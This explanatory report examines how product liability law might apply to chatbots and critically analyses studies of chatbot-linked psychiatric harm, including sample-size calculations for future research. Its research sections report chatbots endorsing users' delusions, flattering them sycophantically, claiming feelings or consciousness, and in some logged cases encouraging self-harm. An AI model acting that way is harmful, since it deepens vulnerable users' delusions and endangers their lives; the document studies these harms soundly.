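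Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to require a warning to people taking its polio vaccine. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this "purely statistical point of view". It held that a maker must weigh both the severity and the frequency of the harm against the benefit. If that leaves a real choice, the person taking the risk must be told. Davis faced a close choice because the vaccine was about as likely to give him polio as to protect him from it. The Surgeon General expected only 0.9 natural cases per million people over 20 that year.

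Nobody could tell which adults were vulnerable. The judge in the shampoo case treated a similar difficulty as a reason not to require a warning, while the *Davis* court concluded that every adult should have the chance to decide. The results are easier to reconcile if severity counts, since paralysis is much worse than most skin reactions. The shampoo reaction was also far rarer. California's Supreme Court later quoted the *Davis* test in explaining its own rule on warnings.

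The Ninth Circuit also said that Wyeth had no duty to warn when it first sold the vaccine, because nobody then knew of the risk or could have foreseen it. The duty arose once experience revealed the danger.

### Warning users or changing the design

A maker may have to warn sensitive users even when it does not have to change the product. In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a deodorant that injured a very small share of its users. The judge in *Mountain* quoted the Second Circuit's view that a maker cannot be required to change a formula that is safe for the "overwhelming majority" of users, but may have to warn the few whom it knows the product would seriously injure.

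The Third Restatement has separate tests for warnings and designs. A warning is inadequate if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. The test for a defective design is the same, except that a reasonable alternative design takes the place of the instructions or warnings. An injured user who challenges a design therefore has to identify a better one, and the court considers its cost and any loss of usefulness to other people when deciding whether it is reasonable.

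Green could point to a good alternative, because manufacturers could already make powder-free gloves with less latex protein in the 1980s. In one study, 75% of latex-sensitive people reacted to high-protein gloves, but only 7% reacted to low-protein ones. Such a change protects the sensitive minority with little burden on other users.

However, Green did not have to meet the Third Restatement's alternative-design test. Under Wisconsin law in 2001, a jury had to decide only whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, not whether the maker could have known of the risk. The court thought the Restatement's test would make injured people prove more than they would in a negligence case. Justice Diane Sykes dissented, arguing that consumers rarely have specific expectations about design and that few states still relied on consumer expectations alone. Steenson (1998),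 in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, notes that Minnesota, like Wisconsin, did not require plaintiffs to prove a feasible alternative design.

### The eggshell skull

Under a different rule, wrongdoers are liable for the full injury they cause, even if the victim was unusually fragile. If a careless driver lightly knocks someone and fractures their abnormally thin skull, the driver must pay for the whole injury, even though most people would only have been bruised.

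*Steinhauser v. the Hertz Corporation* (1970), also from the Second Circuit, applied this "eggshell skull" rule to psychosis. A rented car crossed a double yellow line and hit the car carrying 14-year-old Cynthia Steinhauser. Nobody suffered a bodily injury, but within minutes she became highly agitated. Over the following days she came to believe that knives and bullets were coming through the windows, and doctors diagnosed schizophrenia. Her psychiatrists testified that she was predisposed to the illness and that the accident had set it off.

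The trial judge made the plaintiff's lawyer choose between saying that she had been perfectly normal before the accident and admitting that she already had schizophrenia. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the medical evidence supported neither description. If the accident had triggered a latent illness, she could still recover damages despite her predisposition. But the defendants could try to show that she might have developed schizophrenia anyway, and a jury could reduce the damages to reflect that chance.

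The eggshell rule determines how much a wrongdoer pays, not whether there was a wrong. In Cynthia's case, the car crossed a double yellow line, which endangers everyone on the road. If it had stayed in its lane and the mere sight of it had triggered her illness, her vulnerability would not have given her a claim. Nor could the rule help Mrs Mountain, because the shampoo's maker had broken no duty. But if a product's design is defective for ordinary users, an unusually sensitive user can rely on the rule to claim for a much worse injury than most people would have suffered.

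### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. A family could therefore lose its claim for the death even if the defendant had clearly been careless.

One exception applies when the defendant's wrong causes a mental illness that destroys the person's ability to make a free choice. The *Steinhauser* court cited *Pigney v. Pointer's Transport Services*, a 1957 English case in which a family recovered damages after head injuries led to an anxiety disorder and then to suicide. The New York Supreme Court's *Fuller v. Preis* (1972) concerned a surgeon who died by suicide about seven months after a car collision, and New York's highest court later ruled in that case that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. A longer interval between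 the injury and the suicide may make it harder to rule out other causes, so evidence of what happened in between becomes more important.

Another exception applies when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or prison may have towards someone known to be at risk. Excusing a hospital because the patient died by suicide would make little sense when its duty was to prevent that death. Chatbot developers do not have custody of their users, but pending lawsuits may show whether knowing about a user's suicidal thoughts is enough to create a similar duty.

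### The vulnerable consumer in European law

European consumer law also distinguishes between ordinary and vulnerable people, but mainly to control how companies sell. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the normal test of a practice is its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average. *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) explains that courts do not ask how many people a practice actually influenced.

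Article 5(3) sets a different standard for practices likely to distort the economic behaviour only of "a clearly identifiable group" who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this effect, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. According to Ondrejová, this standard applies even if the trader did not target the group and nobody suffered actual harm.

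A European court can protect a small group without first deciding whether it contains a substantial number of people. But the group must be clearly identifiable, which is difficult when vulnerability is temporary. Ondrejová counts passing states such as acute distress as vulnerability, but notes that these groups usually have vague boundaries. The directive covers only economic behaviour. It could apply to a chatbot that pressed a delusional user to buy a subscription, but worsening the delusion would not by itself be a breach.

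### A chatbot that harms 1 user in 10,000

Suppose courts treat a chatbot as a product. Each year it worsens delusions in 10,000 of its 100 million users, or 1 in 10,000, but at first its maker does not know this.

Under either Restatement, the maker would be liable only if it should have known of the danger. Ordinary testing could easily miss it. By the rule of three, about 30,000 people would have to use the chatbot for a year without a case before the maker could rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000. But a tester could discover the danger, without learning how common it is, by pretending to believe that the neighbours are spies and seeing whether the chatbot agrees. If a reasonable developer would have run that test, a court could find that the maker should have known. Under Wisconsin's 2001 rule, the maker could be liable for a defective design even if nobody could have known of the danger.

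Once the maker learns of the harm, the next question is whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is substantial. It is about five times the highest rate in the oyster case, but only 1/500 of the lower rate in the isocyanate cases. The maker might win on that number alone. Injured users could answer that the risk is concentrated in an identifiable group. If 1% of users had a history of psychosis and they accounted for half the cases, their risk would be 1 in 200. Users could also rely on *Davis*, because severe delusions can ruin a life and the rate is at least 100 times that of the vaccine injuries. A duty to warn is therefore likely, unless the danger has become so well known that a warning would add nothing.

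Whether the maker must also change the chatbot depends on the alternatives. If a version that stopped endorsing delusions would halve the harm and remain just as useful to everyone else, refusing to adopt it would be hard to defend. Keeping the existing design would be easier to defend if the only remedy were to refuse every conversation about religion or personal troubles. The maker can update the chatbot for all users at once, so it would have less excuse for delay than a company that must fix products already in people's homes.

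In Europe, the maker's new knowledge would make it easier to prove that the maker could foresee the effect on people with psychotic illness, but Article 5(3) would still apply only to practices that affect economic decisions.

Even a user who proved a breach would have to show that it probably caused their own injury. Suppose delusions worsen in 40,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users in a year, and would have worsened in 30,000 of those users even without the chatbot. The chatbot would then have harmed 10,000 people, but each of the 40,000 would have only a 25% chance of being one of them. To win, a user would need more specific evidence, such as chat logs showing that a delusion grew as the chatbot encouraged it. In a claim about a missing warning, the user would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, which may be difficult for someone who was already losing touch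 with reality.

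## What do the existing figures on chatbots and psychiatric harm measure?

The numbers in that example are hypothetical, because nobody knows how many people chatbots make ill. Some of the existing figures are counts of signs of illness in users' messages, some are counts of notes in patients' records, and others are counts of people who came forward to describe harm. People often quote these figures as if they answered the question, but none of them measures attributable risk, because the researchers did not compare chatbot users with otherwise similar non-users.

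### Signs of illness in ChatGPT messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the best-known figure, that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three percentages can't be added together because some users fall into more than one group.

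The denominator is everyone who used ChatGPT that week, then about 800 million people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the psychosis and mania group at 560,000 people and the suicidal planning group at 1.2 million. By September 2026, when OpenAI published *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. At the 2025 rates, the two groups would now number at least 700,000 and 1.5 million. But the rates may have changed, and MentalHealthBench tests how well models respond to users and does not provide a new count of users in distress.

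OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs of each problem, and a system flags conversations that seem to match. OpenAI did not examine any of the people involved. It warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. It also accepts that a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people by mistake.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the system catches 80% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and consider two possible error rates among everyone else:

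| Per million weekly users | 1 in 2,000 others flagged by mistake | 1 in 10,000 others flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 250 | 750 |
| Those the system catches | 200 | 600 |
| Mistaken flags | 500 | 100 |
| All flags | 700 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |

Both error rates are very low, and both produce OpenAI's 0.07%, but the true number is three times as high in one column as in the other. OpenAI did not give the system's error rates in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell which column is closer to reality.

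Even a correct flag does not show that ChatGPT harmed the user. The share of users OpenAI flags in a week is about a seventh of the yearly prevalence of psychotic illness among Australian adults, so if ChatGPT's users resemble them, every flagged user could be someone who would have been ill anyway. The figure could also miss people whom ChatGPT did harm, since the system analyzes only what they type. It would not flag someone who believes ChatGPT is a god but asks it only for recipes that week.

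A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people show signs over a year. The yearly share is still 0.07% if the same users show signs every week, but 52 times as high, or about 3.6%, if different users do each week. Reporters sometimes get the period wrong. For example, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, gives 0.07% as the monthly share.

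### Conversations that may distort beliefs

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a figure that looks almost the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. The second model found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of all the conversations. In some of these, Claude had agreed with users who believed that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets.

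The percentage is a share of conversations, not people, so someone who has 20 such conversations in a week counts 20 times. It also depends on what other people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where problems of this kind are uncommon. If more programmers started using Claude, the percentage would fall without anyone else becoming safer.

The severe category is also broad, covering both conversations in which the chatbot confirms a delusion and those in which it provides fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's grades with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. But there are only four levels, and a conversation that a person rated moderate and Claude rated severe would pass this check. Such errors could change the result a great deal, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations are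 graded severe.

The study's figure of 0.048% comes closer to measuring harm. It is the share of conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The true figure is probably higher, since people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot. But a distorted belief is not necessarily an illness. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, and a user who isn't psychotic may still wrongly conclude from a chatbot's answers that an ex-partner is a narcissist.

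About 1 in 300 conversations with Claude showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This figure reflects who talks to Claude but doesn't measure how Claude affected them.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations.

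### What doctors write down

Unlike chat logs, patients' records contain diagnoses, but "AI psychosis" is not one of them, so researchers have to search doctors' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and read what they find. Most of the 97 people who answered a professional survey in early 2026 did not want "AI psychosis" to become a diagnosis, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*.

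Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched patient notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, there were more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, from September 2022 to June 2025. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

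Doctors write down what seems clinically important, so a patient whose delusions involve ChatGPT is much more likely to get a note about it than one who uses it for homework. The 30% figure (38 of 126) is therefore not the share of chatbot-using psychiatric patients whom chatbots harm. Despite this bias, the notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

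The largest study of this kind, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. Of these, 73 had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI in a relevant way. In 17 cases the use was neutral, such as looking for recipes. In another 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes did not mention any chatbot use. In the remaining 28, or 0.013% of all 215,712 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse.

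The researchers then judged the chatbot's role in those 28 cases. They concluded that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and precipitated new ones in 3. In 6 cases the AI had become the subject of the delusion, and 1 case fitted none of the categories. The raters worked from doctors' notes rather than chat logs, using categories that nobody has clinically validated. The line between amplifying and precipitating is uncertain because a doctor who first meets a patient in hospital may not know whether the patient's suspicions began before or after heavy ChatGPT use.

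Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis. This is consistent with the finding that chatbots precipitated symptoms in only three patients, because a chatbot may worsen an illness that nobody has diagnosed yet. At least 14 of the 17 had a history of psychiatric medication, since all but 3 of the 28 did, although some may have started it during the episode.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable, since only 3 of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. This is plausible, but the way doctors take notes could explain part of the difference. At a first episode, doctors try to find out what has changed in a patient's life, and they would naturally record heavy chatbot use. Using a chatbot for recipes is more likely to come up at a routine appointment with someone who has been ill for years.

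### How many cases do the records miss?

Neither hospital system routinely recorded whether patients used chatbots. The Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 0.2%, and actual use must be far higher. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys covered only chatbot users, and few have covered psychiatric patients. But if just one in ten of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, the notes would mention only about 2% of those roughly 5,400 users.

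Therapists who are asked directly report much more chatbot use among their patients. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey in which as many as 77% of psychologists said their patients were using AI. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots alongside their doctors, points out that a patient may admit to using a chatbot but not say what they discussed. The doctor might then write "uses ChatGPT" and miss the harm.

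Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that he and his colleagues are seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". The number of harmful cases in the notes rose over time, but he thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. If doctors began asking every patient about chatbots, the recorded number could rise sharply even if the true number fell.

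The records may also include cases that would have happened anyway. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was one of several interacting factors, and not the main one. A search for "ChatGPT" would find this patient's record, and a reader could reasonably classify the case as psychosis made worse by a chatbot. But it is hard to know how much less ill the patient would have been without the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

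The records could understate the harm by missing cases or overstate it by including illness that had other causes. The missing cases probably affect the total more, since doctors left so much chatbot use out of their notes. Dolan (2026) reports the Vanderbilt result under the headline *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, which goes too far because the study found only that the problem was rarely documented.

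### Does the Vanderbilt figure "converge" with OpenAI's?

Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These results don't make each other more believable, as they would if the two teams had measured the same thing in different ways and got similar answers.

The Vanderbilt figure is less than a fifth of OpenAI's figure for users. It is close to OpenAI's figure for messages, but a share of messages cannot confirm a share of patients, because one person can send thousands of messages, most of them about ordinary things.

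The periods and populations are also very different. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness among all its users in one week. Bergson and colleagues counted psychiatric patients, over 40 months, whom chatbots seemed to have made worse. People in mental health care should show signs of psychosis more often than the average ChatGPT user. Even at the average rate, OpenAI's system would have flagged about 151 of the 215,712 patients in a single week if all of them had used ChatGPT, and about 15 if only one in ten had. Vanderbilt's doctors documented 28 cases in the full 40 months.

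The two figures could both be right despite this gap. If a patient with schizophrenia described hearing voices, and the chatbot replied sensibly and did no harm, OpenAI's system would flag the patient but Bergson and colleagues would not count them. But the calculation shows that neither figure is evidence for the other.

Bergson and colleagues also describe their estimate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. They counted 28 cases, all with that diagnosis, but divided by all 215,712 patients who received mental health care, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, that share would be about 0.26%, 20 times the published figure.

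By coincidence, the Danish study matches OpenAI's figure even more closely, since 38 divided by 54,000 is also 0.07%. The Danish cases include eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and come from nearly three years of notes, and the 54,000 were all psychiatric patients. Counting only the 11 patients with worsened delusions would give 0.02%. If doctors had asked every patient about chatbots, the figure might have been several times higher than 0.07%.

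### People who come forward

Other researchers have started with people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. The Human Line Project, a support group for such people and their families, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts. Of these, 95 came from the affected person and 90 from a relative, partner or someone else.

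Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the accounts (55%) clearly described delusions. In about half of these, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. People mentioned a hospital admission in 39 accounts, the loss of a job in 31, and a death by suicide in four.

Like spontaneous reports about medicines, these accounts have no known denominator. The form was also meant for people who already blamed a chatbot, so the 55% applies to those who filled it in, not to chatbot users in general. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records. The first two raters agreed on whether an account described a delusion in only 71% of cases, and a third rater settled the rest. It is hard to tell from a few paragraphs whether someone is fully convinced of a false belief or only toying with a strange idea.

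Overall, 32% of the accounts mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis. This figure does not show that most of the people had been healthy, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among people who described their own experience, 55% mentioned a diagnosis, although only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Morrin and colleagues present their results as preliminary detection of a signal and warn against reading them as evidence of prevalence or cause.

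*Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* summarizes a January 2026 *New York Times* article on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, over 30 of whom described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The newspaper's reporters had also documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots since the previous year. The proportion of clinicians who described emergencies does not show how common such cases are among clinicians generally, because those with a striking case had more reason to talk to a reporter. The number of patients is also unclear, because two clinicians might have treated the same patient and one might have treated several. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that one Vanderbilt psychologist told the newspaper about seven patients in a single year.

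News coverage gives an even more selective picture. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with enough information to classify, 35 (57%) concerned a death by suicide, compared with only four of the 90 accounts that relatives and others sent to the Human Line Project. Journalists cover deaths and lawsuits more than short episodes that end in recovery, and a widely reported death is counted once for each article about it. Only 1 of the 61 articles cited police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots.

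*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. That is a tiny number for products with hundreds of millions of users, but few people in a mental health crisis would think to write to a consumer protection agency.

### What happened in the conversations

Chat logs can show what a chatbot told someone who became delusional, without relying on the person's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled each message using 28 categories, such as whether the user showed delusional thinking or the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

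More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots often told users that their ideas were very important, and about 21% of the chatbots' messages implied that they had feelings or were conscious. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in only 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

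These percentages describe 19 people who volunteered because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample could not include users who stayed well. The study cannot show how often sycophancy leads to delusions, because millions of other people may have received equally flattering answers without becoming ill. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar users who were not harmed.

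In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both prompted such declarations and stayed longer, and the logs are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

The study does show how often its automated flags were wrong. The model labelled 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and human reviewers confirmed 69 of them, or 85%. It labelled 133 as expressing violent thoughts, and reviewers confirmed 82, or 62%. The logs came from people in serious trouble, so real signs were relatively common. Such signs are much rarer in ordinary users' conversations, so a larger share of a similar system's flags would probably be wrong there. These results don't establish the error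 rate of OpenAI's own system, but they show why outsiders need to know it. Moore and colleagues recommend that developers check such estimates by hand and publish their methods.

### Why nobody can pool the figures

The studies differ in almost everything that would have to match before anyone could combine them:

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All weekly ChatGPT users | One week, 2025 | Automated flags |
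| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% with severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Grading by AI |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients with psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Keyword search and human raters |
| Olsen and colleagues | 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Keyword search and human readers |
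| Morrin and colleagues | 102 accounts of delusions | 185 accounts of harm | August 2025 to February 2026 | Online form and human raters |
| *New York Times* survey | More than 30 clinicians who described emergencies | More than 100 clinicians | Published January 2026 | Clinicians' own accounts |
| Chung and colleagues | 36 cases | No known denominator | September 2025 to January 2026 | Search of news articles |
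| Moore and colleagues | 19 users with signs of delusion | No known denominator | Logs collected September 2025 to January 2026 | Volunteers' logs, labelled by AI |

A combined figure from the two hospital studies would describe neither hospital system, although these studies look the easiest to combine. Together they found 66 patients among about 270,000, or 0.024%. Only the Danish researchers counted eating disorders, and the American data, from Vanderbilt, run ten months longer, into a period when more people were using chatbots. The larger sample would just make the combined figure look more reliable.

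Adding up the cases would not give a reliable total either, because the same person can appear in several collections. The psychologist who told the *New York Times* about seven patients works at Vanderbilt, so some of those patients may be among the 28 in the hospital's study. The Human Line Project supplied the 185 accounts and some of the 19 chat logs. One psychiatrist told the newspaper about a health worker who believed her dead brother was communicating with her. The health worker appears to be the 26-year-old woman whose case doctors had already published.

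Different reviews can include the same cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists the 36 cases from the news as one entry in a table, alongside other reviews. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Morrin and others had earlier studied 17 cases in articles published between April and June 2025. Some of those people may also appear in later coverage. Because researchers rightly remove names, nobody can find all the duplicates.

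The chatbots have changed too. In the accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, around the time of an unusually sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and 81% of the conversations in the chat logs were with GPT-4o. In August 2026, Transluce, which tests AI models, published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o and some other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of them, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Real users would not experience these rates, because the simulated users included many deliberately difficult cases. But the results suggest that someone with early psychosis would now get a different response than many of the patients and volunteers in these studies did.

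## What data would show how often chatbots cause psychiatric harm?

Newer models respond better to simulated delusional users, but simulations cannot show how many real people fall ill. Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year. At the Australian rate, about 5,000 of them would have a psychotic illness at some point in that year (the prevalence). Perhaps 297 would have a first episode of psychosis (the incidence). If 270 of those 297 would have fallen ill without the chatbot, the chatbot caused the other 27 cases.

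A survey or a health register can show how many users are ill. To count new cases, researchers also need to know when each person fell ill and whether they were already using a chatbot. To estimate how many cases the chatbot caused, they need to compare its users with otherwise similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* sorts 119 publications into five categories, none of which consists of such comparisons.

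Such a comparison gives a net figure. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in 40 people and prevented it in 10 others, for example by persuading them to see a doctor early, the comparison would show 30 extra cases.

### How many first episodes would happen anyway?

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from around the world and estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 have a first episode of psychosis each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). If ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users had first episodes at that rate, there would be about 320,000 among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mental health.

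If the chatbot raised the rate by 10%, it would cause about 32,000 more first episodes a year, but case reports would not reveal the increase. A clinic that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see 110, and chance alone often moves such a count by 10 or more. The ten extra patients would be hard to pick out, since many of the other 100 would also have used a chatbot.

Researchers could not find the extra cases by counting every first episode among users and subtracting the expected number. The confidence interval for the expected number runs from 264,000 to 380,000, a range more than three times as large as the number of extra cases they would be looking for.

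The true uncertainty is larger still, because rates differ greatly by place and counting method. Jongsma and colleagues found about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia in registers covering a whole health system as in studies that counted people when they first contacted a service. Men had a 44% higher rate of psychosis than women. Nearly four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, and their review covered only people aged 18 to 64, while chatbots have users of almost every age and in most countries. A convincing study would therefore have to count users and non-users in the same places, by the same method and over the same period.

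First episodes may also be the smaller part of the problem. Raters at Vanderbilt thought chatbots had worsened existing symptoms far more often than they had brought on new ones. Suppose that 0.5% of the 1.2 billion users, or 6 million people, already have a psychotic illness, and that 30% of them relapse each year without any effect from chatbots. That is 1.8 million relapses. If chatbots increased that number by 10%, they would add 180,000 relapses, more than five times the number of extra first episodes. These inputs are guesses, since nobody knows how many people with psychotic illness use chatbots, but a study that counted only first episodes could miss most of the harm.

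### How large would a study have to be?

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of person-years needed in each of two equal groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the rate of first episodes among non-users and r₁ is the rate among users. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. The squared bracket is about 7.85.

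If non-users have 27 first episodes per 100,000 person-years and users have 50% more, r₀ is 0.00027 and r₁ is 0.000405. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.000675 ÷ 0.000135², or about 290,000 person-years in each group.

| Increase in risk among users | Person-years per group | Expected first episodes, non-users | Expected first episodes, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 50% | 290,000 | 78 | 118 |
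| 10% | 6.1 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Detecting a 10% increase takes roughly 21 times as many people as detecting a 50% increase, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting the 10% increase would also require about 3,460 first episodes of psychosis. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, one of the largest projects of its kind, included 2,774 first episodes from 17 areas in six countries over five years.

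These figures account for chance, but not for differences between the groups other than chatbot use, for people dropping out or for mistaken diagnoses. If the records contained one mistaken diagnosis for every true first episode among non-users, and the same number of mistakes among users, the study would need about 520,000 person-years per group instead of 290,000 to detect the 50% increase.

### Measuring the dose and the illness

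Who counts as exposed matters even more. Suppose chatbots raise the risk by 50%, but only for the heaviest 5% of users. The average increase across all users would be just 2.5%, and a study comparing all users with non-users would need about 94 million person-years per group. If researchers could identify the heavy users and compare them with similar people, they would need only 290,000. Records of how much each person used a chatbot could therefore make an otherwise impossible study feasible.

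Researchers could measure dose by hours of use, but they would also want the length of the longest session, the amount of use at night and the model version. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the danger builds up over a long exchange. They point out that many safety tests last about five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. A person who asks 200 unrelated questions may use a chatbot for as many hours as someone who spends a week elaborating one suspicion. To tell these users apart, researchers need to examine the chatbot's replies, for example by counting how many times it endorsed an implausible belief.

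Researchers need a definition of the illness that does not depend on the chat logs. If they used the same messages to measure both exposure and illness, people who wrote more would have more chances to be counted as ill. Messages are also a poor guide to a person's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues note that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and that two users can write similar things in very different mental states.

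A diagnosis made in a clinic avoids this problem but brings others. Augustin and colleagues note that in most published cases nobody carried out a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new illness, a flare-up of an old one or an odd belief that fell short of a delusion. Researchers should choose their outcomes before they see the data and count new illness, relapse and suicidal crisis separately. Clinicians who assess patients for the study should not know who used a chatbot, because a doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" may be quicker to diagnose psychosis in someone who mentions ChatGPT.

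### Linking chat logs to health records

Developers have records of when people used their chatbots, and health services have records of when people fell ill, so the most direct way to find the rate of illness among users is to link the two. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, where possible, link the transcripts to later events in health records, such as hospital admissions, self-harm and changes of medication. They hope this will replace anecdotes with denominators and effect sizes.

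Reports of suspected cases cannot show how common harm is because they don't cover all users. Researchers would also have to recruit ordinary users, most of whom will stay well. Detecting a 50% increase would require following 580,000 people for a year. If 1 user in 100 agreed to take part, researchers would need to send 58 million invitations, which only the largest developers could do. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 12 million person-years, equivalent to following 6 million people for two years.

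Requiring consent also affects who takes part. Someone who believes a technology company is spying on them is unlikely to let it share their chat logs. People may be too ill to give valid consent when their messages are most informative, so it would be better to ask them while they are well and let them withdraw later. Chat logs also contain details about relatives, colleagues and former partners who have not consented.

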